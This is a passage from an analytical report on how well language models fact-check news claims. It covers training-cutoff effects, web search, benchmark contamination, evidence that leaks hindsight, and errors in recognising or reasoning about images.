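Rothermel and colleagues describe this as a strong bias toward rating claims as faulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro shows it most clearly. Its error of 0.049 on faulty claims amounts to about one reversal in 80, but its error of 1.210 on sound claims could mean that it reversed as many as 30% of them. Some of its success with faulty claims must therefore come from a general tendency to reject claims. Still, its accuracy of 81% on a balanced set of new claims is better than guessing, which suggests that background knowledge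 and a sense of what is plausible can help a good deal in judging a claim without any memory of the event.

The cause of the bias is less certain. Published fact-checks mostly concern falsehoods, so a model trained on them may learn that claims submitted for checking are usually false. The model also has nothing in its memory to support a true report of a recent event, such as the capture of Maduro. When a false claim is rewritten to be true, it keeps the same subject and pictures, so a model that associates the subject with falsehood may reject the corrected version too.

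The rewriting does not seem to be the main cause. Rothermel and colleagues compared 147 sound claims in their original wording with 300 rewritten ones. GPT-5.2's error was 0.577 on the originals and 0.460 on the rewritten claims, while Gemini 3 Pro's was 0.264 on the originals and 0.270 on the rewritten claims. If rewriting had made sound claims look false, the originals should have been easier to judge. If anything, GPT-5.2's result suggests that rewriting a claim to correct it may leave small stylistic clues that help a model accept it.

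With a bias like this, a model's overall score depends heavily on the mix of claims. If 99% of the claims were faulty, Gemini 3.1 Pro's error without search would be 0.99 × 0.049 + 0.01 × 1.210, or about 0.06, which is within the limit of 0.1. If 90% were sound, it would be about 1.09, worse than never giving a verdict. The first mix is similar to what fact-checkers publish, while the second is probably closer to what people read in an ordinary newspaper. VeriTaS's even split lies between them, so its overall figures do not represent error rates for everyday use.

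### What search changed

In the search condition, a model could make up to five Google searches per claim. For each search it got short extracts from the results and the full text of up to three pages. Rothermel and colleagues removed pages published after the claim's date, which kept later fact-checks out of the results.

Search cut the error of Qwen 3.5 by 64%, Claude Opus 4.6 by 60% and Gemini 3 Flash by 56%. It cut the error of GPT-5.2 and Gemma 4 by about half, and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro by 39%. Llama 4 Maverick's error fell by only 8%, and GPT-4o did not improve.

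Most of the gain was on sound claims. Gemini 3 Flash's error on them fell from 1.097 to 0.371, while its error on faulty claims barely changed. Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got worse on faulty claims. This pattern would be expected if models without search reject true news because it is missing from their training data. A confirming report removes that reason for doubt, but a report that only seems to confirm a faulty claim can lead a model to accept it.

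With search, GPT-4o's share of right answers rose from 45.3% to 59.6%, but its squared error also rose slightly, from 0.826 to 0.841. The average squared error per wrong answer, calculated as before, rose from about 1.5 to 2.1. Search seems to have replaced many of GPT-4o's hedged answers with firm ones. Most of the new firm answers were right, but enough were the opposite of the correct verdict to cancel the benefit. Squared error rose on claims with images, from 1.050 to 1.141, and fell on claims with videos, from 0.759 to 0.702.

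Luo and colleagues also used GPT-4o for their two checkers, and the one with search labelled more real videos as fake than the one without. In VeriTaS, GPT-4o's error on sound claims was still 1.362 after searching, the highest of the eight models. The newer models' results suggest that this weakness comes more from GPT-4o than from searching itself, although Llama 4 Maverick, from 2025, did little better.

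With search, six of the eight models still made larger errors on videos than on images. The six included both Gemini models, even though they processed the videos directly while the other models tested received five frames and a transcript of the speech. Rothermel and colleagues saw a noticeable disadvantage outside English only for GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5. With search, GPT-5.2's error was 0.393 on non-English claims and 0.261 on English ones, and Qwen 3.5's was 0.354 and 0.237.

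Two fact-checking systems running on Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Claude with plain search, which had an error of 0.183. DEFAME, which gathers evidence with several tools before it reaches a verdict, had an error of 0.282. Loki, an open-source fact-checker, had an error of 1.638. Its error was only 0.080 on faulty claims but 3.195 on sound ones, close to the 4 it would get by rejecting them all outright.

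The best result in the test, Claude's 0.183, amounts to about one complete reversal in 22 verdicts. It comes from a model of early 2026, and newer models may do better, but the same claims can no longer test all of them fairly. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, has a cutoff of June 2026, so its training data may include the fact-checks from the first quarter. Testing it on unfamiliar news requires claims from the second half of 2026.

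### RealFactBench and the "unknown" answer

An older test, RealFactBench, found a larger drop. It is the source of the purple lobster example and contains about 6,000 claims, 42% of them with images. Yang and colleagues divided the claims into general knowledge (23%), rumours (51%) and reported events (26%). A model can answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and the Unknown Rate is the share of claims it answers with "unknown". A high rate can mean sensible caution or a failure to use what the model knows, so readers also need a measure of correctness. Yang and colleagues use macro-F1, given here in percent, and a correlation between verdicts and right answers that runs from −1 to +1, with 0 for guessing.

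GPT-4o's F1 fell from 70.07 on claims from before 2024 to 48.74 on claims described as coming from "after 2025", and its Unknown Rate rose from 7.5% to 29%. The later claims are presumably from 2025 itself, since the collection ends that year. All seven models compared did worse on the later claims. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's F1 fell least, from 72.91 to 64.36, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell most, from 67.92 to 45.40.

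GPT-4o's extra "unknown" answers covered some of the later claims it couldn't judge, but far from all of them. It still gave a verdict on 71% of the later claims, and its correlation with the right answers fell from 0.405 to −0.022, no better than guessing. If the scoring treats "unknown" answers as misses, they may account for part of the fall in F1, and a model would lose points for becoming more careful.

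Models differ greatly in how often they refuse to answer questions about events after their training cutoff. In *LLMLagBench*, which asks text-only questions about dated events, the Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters refused 0.4% of questions before its detected cutoff and 12.6% after it. The version with 27 billion parameters refused 46.1% after its cutoff. The smaller model still answered most questions after its cutoff, although its average score on them was 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 2.

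RealFactBench is weaker evidence than VeriTaS about the cutoff itself, because the claims from its two periods are not matched sets. It uses the same two periods for every model, regardless of the model's cutoff, and the kinds of claims in them may differ. A different mix of claims could change the scores a lot. GPT-4o had an F1 of 64.50 on all claims together, higher than on general knowledge (58.22), rumours (56.25) or events (49.01) separately. This can happen if, for example, the general-knowledge claims are mostly true and the rumours mostly false, because a model then gains points on the mixed set just by telling a textbook fact from a rumour.

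If the later claims were mostly news, that advantage would disappear, and scores would fall even if the cutoff had no effect. GPT-4o's results on the later claims look much like its results on reported events from all years, where it had a correlation of −0.001 and an Unknown Rate of 32.2%. The fall from 70.07 to 48.74 therefore probably reflects both how new the claims are and a change in the kind of claim.

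The comparison also seems to use only the text of the claims, since it includes models such as Llama 3.1 that do not take images. Pictures can change the results. In a separate test on claims with images, showing the picture raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's F1 from 52.07 to 64.28. With the picture, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered more often (its Unknown Rate fell from 40.1% to 16.4%) and was more often right (its correlation with the right answers rose from 0.126 to 0.372).

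To save money, Yang and colleagues tested web search only on claims that the model had first answered wrongly. Search corrected 53% of GPT-4o's wrong answers and 60% of those from Moonshot-V1, a Chinese model. This raised GPT-4o's F1 score from 64.50 to 83.83 and Moonshot-V1's from 63.53 to 86.96. These gains may overstate the benefit of search, because the test left out cases where search could have turned a right answer into a wrong one.

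Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model gets 700 of 1,000 claims right and search corrects 53% of the other 300, raising the total to 859. If search also turned a tenth of the 700 right answers into wrong ones, the total would be 789, and the gain would shrink from about 16 percentage points to 9. VeriTaS applied search to every claim, which makes it the fairer test of what search did for GPT-4o, and it found no improvement in that model's squared error.

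### Studies that found no drop

Quelle and Bovet (2023), in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 3,000 text-only claims that the American fact-checker PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and 2022. Both models had a training cutoff of September 2021. With or without Google searches, accuracy rose over the years and did not drop suddenly after the cutoff.

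Quelle and Bovet suggest that later training on human feedback may have given the models some newer knowledge, but their test was also poorly suited to detecting a drop in accuracy. It had at most 16 months of claims from after the cutoff, and the curve is a yearly rolling average, which would spread a sudden fall over many months. They sampled 500 claims for each of PolitiFact's six ratings, but not the same number for each year. Without search, GPT-3.5 correctly judged 92% of the claims rated "pants on fire" and only 36% of those rated "half true". If "pants on fire" claims were more common in later years, its accuracy would have risen without any new knowledge.

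*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025), a much larger text-only study, reports better results after the cutoff. It tested five models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o was right 72.57% of the time on claims from before its cutoff and 80.45% on later ones. GPT-3.5 improved from 66.05% to 79.75%, and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models from 63.33% to 68.55%, while the larger stayed at around 55%.

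These percentages leave out the claims that a model declined to judge. GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43% of all claims and had an overall accuracy of 73.31%, which is only possible if the accuracy refers to the remaining 57%. A model can raise such a score by declining more often. Suppose it judges 100 old claims and gets 75 right, then declines the hardest 50 of 100 new claims and gets 40 of the rest right. Its accuracy rises from 75% to 80%, but the number of correct verdicts falls from 75 to 40. The published averages do not show whether GPT-4o declined more often after its cutoff in this study, but in RealFactBench it answered "unknown" far more often on the later claims.

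Saju and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5's odds of a correct verdict rose by about 10% with each year that claims became more recent. A long upward trend like this one, or the one in Quelle and Bovet's data, can hide a drop in accuracy at the training cutoff. Saju and colleagues doubt that high accuracy on later claims reflects knowledge of the events. They suggest that models may instead respond to a claim's formality, level of detail and plausibility, and warn that a claim's date is a poor guide to whether a model knows about the event.

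In *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*, Fontana, Corso and colleagues (2025) tested two Llama 3 models and Mixtral 8x7B on English claims, again using text alone. The models' F1 for true claims was clearly lower in 2024 than in earlier years, while their F1 for false claims was higher. This resembles the bias against sound claims in VeriTaS and might suggest that the cutoff hurts only true news.

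The sample does not support that conclusion. For each year from 2013 to 2023, Fontana and colleagues took 25 true and 25 false claims. For 2024 they could find only 30 true claims, and they added 470 false ones. A model's F1 score for true claims depends on how common those claims are, because every false claim the model accepts lowers that score.

A hypothetical model that accepts 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones every year would reproduce both of Fontana and colleagues' results, although it behaves the same before and after the cutoff. On the 275 true and 275 false claims from 2013 to 2023, it correctly accepts 165, wrongly accepts 55 and misses 110, so its F1 for true claims is 2 × 165 / (2 × 165 + 55 + 110), or 0.67. On the 30 true and 470 false claims from 2024, it correctly accepts 18, wrongly accepts 94 and misses 12, so its F1 for true claims falls to 0.25. Its F1 for false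 claims rises from 0.73 to 0.88. Both changes are due to the larger share of false claims in 2024. VeriTaS avoids this problem because sound and faulty claims each make up half of every quarter.

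## Does a new claim always need new knowledge?

The facts that settle a new claim can be decades old. In November 2025, for example, a claim circulated that Ronald Reagan had signed a law in 1986 requiring emergency rooms to treat people regardless of immigration status. He did sign it, and the training data of a model with a 2023 cutoff could easily include that fact. Saju and colleagues suggest that cases like this may partly explain why some models did well on claims from after their cutoffs.

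Checking a single post can require both old and new knowledge. In the Tarnbeck example, a fact-checker needs older knowledge to identify the photograph's origin and recent news to establish whether the dam broke.

### Barron Trump's Senate run

In November 2025 a Facebook post described a gala in Palm Beach at which Barron Trump, the US president's youngest son, supposedly announced that he would run for the Senate. Schenk (2025), in *Fact Check*, rejected the story partly because of two old facts. Barron Trump was born on 20 March 2006, and the Constitution requires senators to be at least 30. He would be 22 at the 2028 election and would not turn 30 until 2036. A model can work out that he is too young without any news from 2025.

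However, these facts show only that he could not serve. He could still have announced a run, so Schenk also looked for traces of the announcement. According to the post, the hashtag #Barron2028 had trended worldwide, but a search of X found only four posts using it since his nineteenth birthday, and none mentioned the Senate. A Google News search found no reports either, which is strong evidence against a story about the president's son. The post also describes the announcement as eight words long but quotes a sentence of twelve.

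A model that relied on the age rule alone would correctly answer "false", but it would have given the same answer if the speech had taken place.

### Comparing a model's memory with a fact-check

*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the Senate claim as an example of contamination in a test made of new claims. The paper calls a claim contaminated for a given model if the model already knows enough to match the evidence that human fact-checkers used. To measure this, the researchers collected 901 English claims from October to December 2025 and tested six models. The claims are newer than every cutoff the models' developers had declared.

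They first give the model the text of the claim and ask it to write a fact-checking article from memory. A second model, GPT-4o-Mini, then extracts the statements of evidence from this article and from the professional one. Finally, a program compares every statement in one list with every statement in the other and pairs them one to one, so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The score is

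*s* = (1 / *n*) × max Σ *f*(*m*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ) *X*(*m*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ)

Here *m*ᵢ is a statement by the model, *e*ⱼ is one of the *n* statements in the professional fact-check, and *f* is their similarity. *X* is 1 if the two are paired and 0 otherwise, and the maximum is over all possible pairings. Dividing by *n* lowers the score when the model leaves out evidence that the professionals used.

Suppose the professional article on the Senate claim yields four statements and the model's article yields three. The similarities in this table are invented.

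| Model's statement | Born in March 2006 | Senators must be 30 | No news reports | Hashtag hardly used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born on 20 March 2006 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Minimum age is 30 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Will be 22 in 2028 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The best pairing matches the birth dates (0.95) and the age rules (0.90), and pairs the model's last statement with the missing news reports (0.35). These add up to 2.20, and dividing by four gives a score of 0.55. If the fact-checker had not mentioned the hashtag, the score would be 2.20 / 3, or 0.73. With a threshold of 0.6, the claim would count as contaminated only if the hashtag were left out, although the model's knowledge is the same either way.

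He and colleagues measure similarity in three ways. METEOR mainly counts shared words, and its threshold is 0.25. The other two measures use embedding models, which turn statements with similar meanings into similar vectors, and their threshold is 0.6. He and colleagues flagged a claim as potentially contaminated if it passed all three thresholds, which gave between 17.09% of the claims (for GPT-5.2) and 29.30% (for Qwen3.5-122B). Using a single measure, the share ranged from 22% to 56%.

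The claims about the Senate and Reagan passed every threshold for all six models. So did a true claim that an English town had cancelled its New Year's fireworks to let a walrus sleep, which Scarborough did in 2022, and a false claim that people over 60 in Britain can get a free lifetime exemption from paying for a TV licence. The actual policy, which dates from 2020, covers people over 75 who receive a certain state benefit. A model's memory is less reliable for the licence claim, because the government or the BBC could have changed the rules after the model's training ended.

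### How far to trust the thresholds

He and colleagues had two specialists label 180 claims as contaminated or not, and used the labels to set the threshold for the embedding measures. At a threshold of 0.6, the two measures agreed with the labels on 75.6% and 82.2% of the claims. These figures are probably a little too high, because the threshold was chosen using the same claims. They are also hard to interpret without knowing how many claims the specialists labelled contaminated. If they labelled 25% contaminated, a rule that never flagged any claim would have agreed with them on 75%.

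Similar wording can also hide a disagreement about facts. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2024 public competition that scored evidence with the same kind of one-to-one matching, using METEOR. Some evidence contradicted the reference by giving different numbers, but still scored high because the wording was similar. In a sample of 278 ratings, the matching score had a correlation of only 0.005 with people's judgements of how much of the reference evidence a system had covered.

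The matching can also miss knowledge that is present. According to *AVeriTeC*, when two groups of people separately gathered evidence for the same 100 claims, their questions and answers had a matching score of only 0.22, below the threshold of 0.25. The groups had often used different sources or different words.

Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, used a test that depends less on wording. They checked whether a sentence written by the model follows logically from the fact-checkers' evidence, so a sentence with the wrong number would fail. GPT-4o-mini wrote at least one passing sentence for 40% to 68% of AVeriTeC's text-only claims, depending on the prompting method. But one sentence may cover only a small part of the evidence, so this definition of contamination is looser in that respect.

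He and colleagues flagged a larger share of claims for GPT-4o-Mini (22.97%) than for GPT-5.2 (17.09%), even though GPT-4o-Mini's cutoff of October 2023 is almost two years earlier. If the flags mainly reflected recent knowledge, GPT-5.2 should have had more. Perhaps most of the flagged claims depend on facts from before late 2023, as the four examples do. The score may also partly reflect how closely a model's writing resembles a fact-checker's.

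The test also uses only the text of each claim, so it cannot detect whether a model recognises an old photograph and may miss contamination in posts with pictures.

### Effects on the scores

To see whether contamination affects verdicts, He and colleagues ran each model in DEFAME, the evidence-gathering system that Rothermel and colleagues also tested on VeriTaS. DEFAME could search Google for web pages and images. The table gives macro-F1 in percent for each model's flagged claims, for the rest of the 901 claims, and for the 154 claims that no measure flagged for any model.

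| Model | Flagged claims | Macro-F1, flagged | Macro-F1, rest | Macro-F1, strict set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17.09% | 57.68 | 52.81 | 51.66 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 22.97% | 56.41 | 46.82 | 39.14 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 22.86% | 61.07 | 52.50 | 50.88 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 20.09% | 61.22 | 49.88 | 48.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.31% | 54.79 | 52.57 | 55.93 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 29.30% | 57.48 | 47.16 | 47.04 |

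Every model did worse on the unflagged claims. Gemini 3.0 Flash dropped the most, by 11.34 points, while the drops for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were not statistically significant.

The 11.34-point loss is a difference between two groups of claims, and contamination raises a model's score on the whole test by much less. Gemini 3.0 Flash, for example, was right on 74.59% of its flagged claims and 66.81% of the rest. Only a fifth of the claims were flagged, so they raised its overall accuracy by about 1.6 points. The effect was largest for Qwen3.5, at about 3.2 points, among the six models.

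Part of the difference may come from how easy the evidence is to find, because facts that a model remembers are often repeated on many web pages. He and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 switched to a new angle in its searches 0.89 times per flagged claim and 1.24 times per unflagged claim. They conclude that memory lets models go straight to the right evidence, but the same pattern would appear if the evidence for flagged claims were easier to find. They checked that the two groups of claims have similar topics and styles, but this does not show that they are equally hard to search for.

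The models' ranking also changed. Gemini 3.0 Flash was best on flagged claims. GPT-5.2 was best on unflagged claims, but it led DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro by at most about 0.3 points, and each model had a different set of unflagged claims. The strict set gives a fairer comparison because all six models judged the same claims. DeepSeek-V3.2, the worst on flagged claims, had the highest score on this set, 55.93%.

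The strict set contains 105 false claims, 30 that the evidence cannot settle, and 19 true ones. A program that always answered "false" would be right 68% of the time, more often than any of the six models. Its macro-F1 would be only 27%, however, so the models distinguish between the classes to some extent. Because there are only 19 true claims, getting one more right or wrong changes a model's recall on them (the share it calls true) by more than five percentage points. The results are therefore good evidence that these models had trouble with unfamiliar claims, but weak evidence about which model was best.

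If many claims from after a cutoff depend on older facts, the rise in models' error on VeriTaS after the cutoff probably understates how much worse they do on claims that need new information.

### Dating the facts instead of the claim

A stricter way to make a test new is to check the date of every fact an answer depends on. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a text-only test for AI systems that search the web, has 335 questions about facts published in the 90 days before the test was created. Human checkers look for an older page that could replace each recent page in a question's evidence, and they discard the question if they can replace them all. This rule would exclude a question about Barron Trump's eligibility but could allow one about what happened at the gala.

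Without search, every model tested answered fewer than 2% of the *LiveBrowseComp* questions correctly. On BrowseComp, the older test used for comparison, one model answered 44.5% correctly without search, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. *LiveBrowseComp* also leaves out events that were famous worldwide, so part of the difference may come from how obscure its events are rather than how recent.

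*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) uses a language model to date facts in a text-only setting. The model estimates the earliest date on which the public could have verified each statement, and is instructed not to count a stable background fact as new just because a later document mentions it.

The model's cutoff is uncertain too. *FinCutBench* (2026) measured a boundary of February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, matching the month Anthropic gives for reliable knowledge. But for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, *LLMLagBench* detected a cutoff of September 2023, ten months before the declared date of July 2024. When asked directly, the model answered September 2021. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may also know about events from a few months after its stated cutoff. He et al. list no cutoff for Qwen3.5, so some of its high share of flagged claims may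 come from pages written in late 2025.

A model may not use a fact even when its training covered it. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a text-only test, asks about places in Vietnam whose administrative units changed in a 2025 reform. One group of questions covers changes that the models had demonstrably learned. When these questions included no date, 12 of 16 models still gave only the old answer 89–100% of the time. The other four, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, did so 6–70% of the time. Telling these four that the present date was after the reform lowered the range to 0–38%.

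### What happens when the names are hidden

Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, looked for memorised outcomes in a different way, using text alone. They had Qwen3-14B judge 2,554 AVeriTeC claims twice without any evidence, first in their original form and then with placeholders instead of names, places and dates. Hiding these details should make any memorised outcomes harder to retrieve.

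Its recall on true claims fell from 0.421 to 0.131, while its overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%. Converting the rates into numbers of claims shows why accuracy fell so much less than recall.

| | Correct with names | Correct without names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 819 true claims | about 345 | about 107 | −238 |
| 1,735 false claims | about 1,468 | about 1,626 | +158 |
| All 2,554 claims | about 1,813 | about 1,733 | −80 |

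Without names, the model answered "false" more often. This was wrong for many true claims but right for many false ones, and the test had more than twice as many false claims as true ones. Overall accuracy therefore changed little, and the model was about as accurate as a program that always answers "false". The change was clearer in macro-F1, which fell from 0.640 to 0.502.

Hiding the names also removes ordinary information, which could explain some of the drop. Lu and Setiawan therefore ran the same test on GPT-2-XL, a model whose training data ends in 2017, before 97.5% of the claims. Its recall on true claims rose from 0.394 to 0.686 when the names were hidden. Phi-4, a newer model whose training covers the period, behaved like Qwen, and its recall fell from 0.277 to 0.039. Lu and Setiawan conclude that most of Qwen's drop comes from memorised outcomes.

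That conclusion is plausible, but GPT-2-XL is a weak comparison. It was right only 60.6% of the time with the names visible, so it may have lacked the general knowledge that makes names useful. A better comparison would be a model as capable as Qwen whose training ended before the events. One of the claims was that Russia had developed a new vaccine against COVID-19. Someone who didn't know the outcome could still use what they know about Russia to judge whether this was likely. The masking program also mistook COVID-19 for a person, so the masked version described a vaccine against a person. Qwen's probability that the claim was true fell from 1.00 to 0.00, which is reasonable because the sentence no longer made sense.

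### Evidence published after the claim

A model can also learn the outcome from the evidence it receives. Lu and Setiawan's example is the claim that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory. Facebook removed posts making this claim in April 2020 but allowed them again in May 2021, because the idea had begun to attract serious attention. A model that judges the April 2020 claim using pages from 2021 has information that no fact-checker had at the time.

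AVeriTeC tried to prevent this by restricting its evidence to pages published before the claim, but it calls the protection approximate. Google sometimes gets publication dates wrong. When the people gathering evidence could not find a claim's date, they used the date of the fact-check, which may have appeared several days later. Schlichtkrull and colleagues report that in the 2024 competition, the documents supplied for some claims included human fact-checks of those claims.

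Lu and Setiawan gave Qwen3-14B up to five pieces of evidence for each of 2,513 AVeriTeC claims. With only evidence they could date to the day of the claim or earlier, the model was right 78.2% of the time. Without the date filter, it was right 84.4% of the time, a gain of 6.3 points before rounding.

Part of this gain comes from having any evidence at all. For 1,361 claims, Lu and Setiawan had no evidence they could date early enough to pass the filter, so the filtered model received none. Removing the filter raised accuracy on these claims by 9.0 points. On the other 1,152 claims, where the model had evidence with and without the filter, the gain was 3.1 points. Lu and Setiawan describe 3.1 of the 6.3 points as strict hindsight, but 3.1 is the gain within the smaller group. Weighted by size, that group contributes about 1.4 points to the total and the larger group about 4.9. Some of the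 4.9 points may also come from hindsight, since some of the evidence the filter removed appeared after the claim.

The missing dates make a more exact division impossible. Lu and Setiawan found a trustworthy publication date for only 40% of the evidence. For another 40% they found only an archive copy's date, and a copy made after the claim does not show when the page first appeared. They found no date for the rest, and they did not check a sample of the recovered dates by hand. Only 7.7% of the evidence that the model received without the filter has a trustworthy date after the claim.

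The effect also depends on the collection. On QuanTemp++, which contains claims about numbers, removing the filter changed accuracy by only 0.05 points, because 91% of the evidence would have passed the filter anyway.

A page with an early publication date can still contain later information. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 forecasting questions with known answers, again using text alone. It limited the searches to pages dated before each question opened. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page still contained important later information. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

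Some of these pages had changed since publication. A database of missile launches first appeared in 2017, but its owners kept updating it through 2023. An article from 2016 listed a December 2023 launch among its related stories. Another page mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023 but gave 2020 as the year of its last update, so a filter that reads the date on the page would have accepted it.

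Such pages can make a model look much better than it is. El Lahib and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b on 93 questions for which at least one page revealed the answer. They measured its forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.242 with pages free of later information and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most. They chose these 93 questions because the answer had leaked, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller. VeriTaS also excludes pages by publication date, so its results with search may be somewhat better than the same models would have achieved on the day each claim appeared.

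## What goes wrong when a story needs expert or local knowledge?

A model with very recent training data can still misjudge a story about a missile fragment, a medical scan or a small town's cemetery. Three gaps can cause such an error. In a recognition gap, the model doesn't know what the picture shows. In a fact gap, it recognises the thing but lacks a fact that the verdict depends on. In a reasoning gap, it has the fact but doesn't use it as a specialist would. These gaps need different remedies. Looking up the missing fact closes a fact gap, but it won't help a model that has mistaken a missile fragment for a drainpipe, because the model will search for information about the wrong object.

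### A missile fragment in the rubble

In early 2026 a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Suppose a post shows a twisted metal cylinder on a heap of rubble, captioned "Part of the Tomahawk that hit the school in Minab". The post is invented, but investigators faced much the same questions about real pictures of the attack.

A model can fail to recognise the object in a picture. An intact Tomahawk is a long cruise missile with small wings, but little of that shape survives an explosion. Identifying munitions takes care even for specialists. At the Open Source Munitions Portal, an online library of munition pictures, weapons specialists review images in several stages (OSMP, 2025). One of its analysts notes that a single picture shows parts from at least three munitions, so naming one fragment correctly may not identify everything in the frame.

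The model must also recognise the place. An investigator writing in New Lines Magazine describes confirming the school's location by matching trees, the pattern of a kerb and the building to a satellite image. Other people had independently found the same coordinates, which made the match more convincing.

A fact gap appears if a model correctly identifies a Tomahawk missile but lacks the information to work out who could have fired it. PolitiFact reports that Bellingcat, a group that investigates from public sources, identified a Tomahawk in a video released by the Iranian news agency Mehr. Japan, the United Kingdom, Australia and the Netherlands also have the American-made missile, but the United States was the only country fighting in the war that had it. A model trained on data up to 2025 could have the list of owners but no information about who was at war in 2026, so filling this gap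 can require both older specialist knowledge and recent news.

A model that knows all this still has a reasoning gap if it answers "true" because the fragment is a Tomahawk and the United States was fighting. Those facts make the caption possible but don't prove it, since the photographer may have found the fragment at another site, or the missile may have hit a different building nearby. To accept the caption, the model has to establish the object, the place, the date and the link between this missile and the damage to the school. If it is 90% sure of each, and the four are independent, the probability that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A model that reports 90% because it is that sure about the missile is overconfident about the caption. Besides examining the missile, Bellingcat's researchers compared trees, buildings and walls in the video with satellite images.

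A single wrong verdict doesn't show which gap caused it, but a researcher can find out by supplying the missing information one piece at a time. If telling the model that the object is a Tomahawk corrects the verdict, the problem was recognition. If the verdict becomes correct only after the researcher also says who owns the missile and who is fighting, the model lacked those facts. If the verdict is still wrong with all of this information, the reasoning is at fault. The studies below run parts of this test, but none runs all of it on news pictures.

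### Having the facts and misusing them

RealFactBench contains two text-only health claims that models got wrong despite having relevant facts. One was "Chance of NOT dying from COVID-19 is 99.96%". Qwen-Plus, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, judged it true. It gave the World Health Organization's estimate of the case fatality ratio as about 0.5–1%, calculated a survival rate of 99–99.5%, and concluded that 99.96% was within a plausible range.

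But 99.96% is outside the range the model had just calculated. The claim implies 4 deaths per 10,000 people, while the model's own figures imply 50 to 100, or 12 to 25 times as many. Comparing death rates makes the error easier to see, because survival rates close to 100% look alike even when the risks differ this much.

Yang and colleagues instead object that subtracting a fatality ratio from one ignores age, other illnesses and local conditions, so the result doesn't give any particular person's chance of survival. A specialist would also ask who is being counted. The case fatality ratio divides deaths by confirmed cases. Dividing by all infections, including untested ones, gives a lower figure, and dividing by the whole population gives a lower one still. The claim doesn't specify a denominator, so the same percentage could be nearly right on one reading and far off on another. GPT-4o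 rejected the claim because the risk varies with age, health and vaccination.

The other claim concerned diatomaceous earth, a rock made of the shells of microscopic algae and used in pesticides and food filters. According to the claim, it contains silica that is important for absorbing minerals, water and vitamins, kills parasites and "detoxes the body". Llama 3.1 70B answered "true", with the explanation that the substance may help with mineral absorption, dries out parasites and might bind toxins, although this last effect was "not universally accepted".

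The model's own hedges should have prevented that verdict. A possible mechanism doesn't establish a health benefit, which normally takes trials in people, and a powder that dries out insects on a kitchen floor may do nothing in a wet gut. The claim also makes several assertions, and the true one about silica doesn't prove the others. DeepSeek-V3 rejected the claim because such health claims lack rigorous scientific support.

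This example also shows how the gaps can overlap. Yang and colleagues report that there is no scientific evidence of health benefits from eating the substance. If Llama had learned otherwise from its training data, its error came from false information as well as a low standard of proof, and better reasoning alone might not have corrected it.

### Pictures that need a trained eye

*M2-Verify* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models read scientific and medical figures. The model is given a figure from a research paper with its caption, and has to decide whether they support a claim. A misleading health post may also pair a real scan with a wrong description, although the test items are not news posts.

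The collection has 469,264 items, of which 15,953 are medical. A language model extracted true claims from the papers and altered some to make them false. In medicine, it might change "no evidence of" a condition to "evidence of" it, or move a finding to a neighbouring part of the body. The model being tested gets the relevant figure and caption and doesn't need to search for anything, so its mistakes come mainly from errors in recognition or reasoning, or from missing background knowledge.

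The best open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 85.8% on medical claims that swapped normal and abnormal, 61.6% on claims that shifted a location, and 48.2% on claims that reversed a comparison, such as which of two things was larger. All the altered claims are false, so these scores should be the percentages that the model rejected, and random guessing would reject half. InternVL3-8B scored only 20.5% on shifted locations, so it accepted about four in five. In one case, it accepted a false claim about a gastric balloon because it failed to tell the stomach from the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine, on an X-ray.

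Removing the picture lowered GPT-4o-mini's macro-F1 on the medical items from 73.0% to 56.4%, but lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's only from 70.4% to 68.1%, so Qwen got most of its medical score from the words. Ansari and colleagues had discarded items that a model could settle from the caption alone, but some clues evidently remained in the wording of the claims. A model can therefore score well on medical images despite a wide recognition gap.

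Ansari and colleagues also describe a model that reported six layers in a diagram of a speech-recognition system, although the diagram shows twelve. They attribute this error to the model relying on its memory instead of the picture. But the false claim it was checking also gave the number as six, so the model may have repeated the claim.

The wording of a question can also hide a gap in what a model recognises. *SAMChat (2025)*, a study of overhead images, tested the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL on pictures of military sites. The model identified more of them when asked "Is this a military area?", which told it what to look for, than when asked to "Explain the image". The comparison counts only correctly identified military sites, so a model that always answered "yes" to the leading question would get a perfect score. In the missile example, "Is this a Tomahawk?" would be a similarly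 poor test of recognition.

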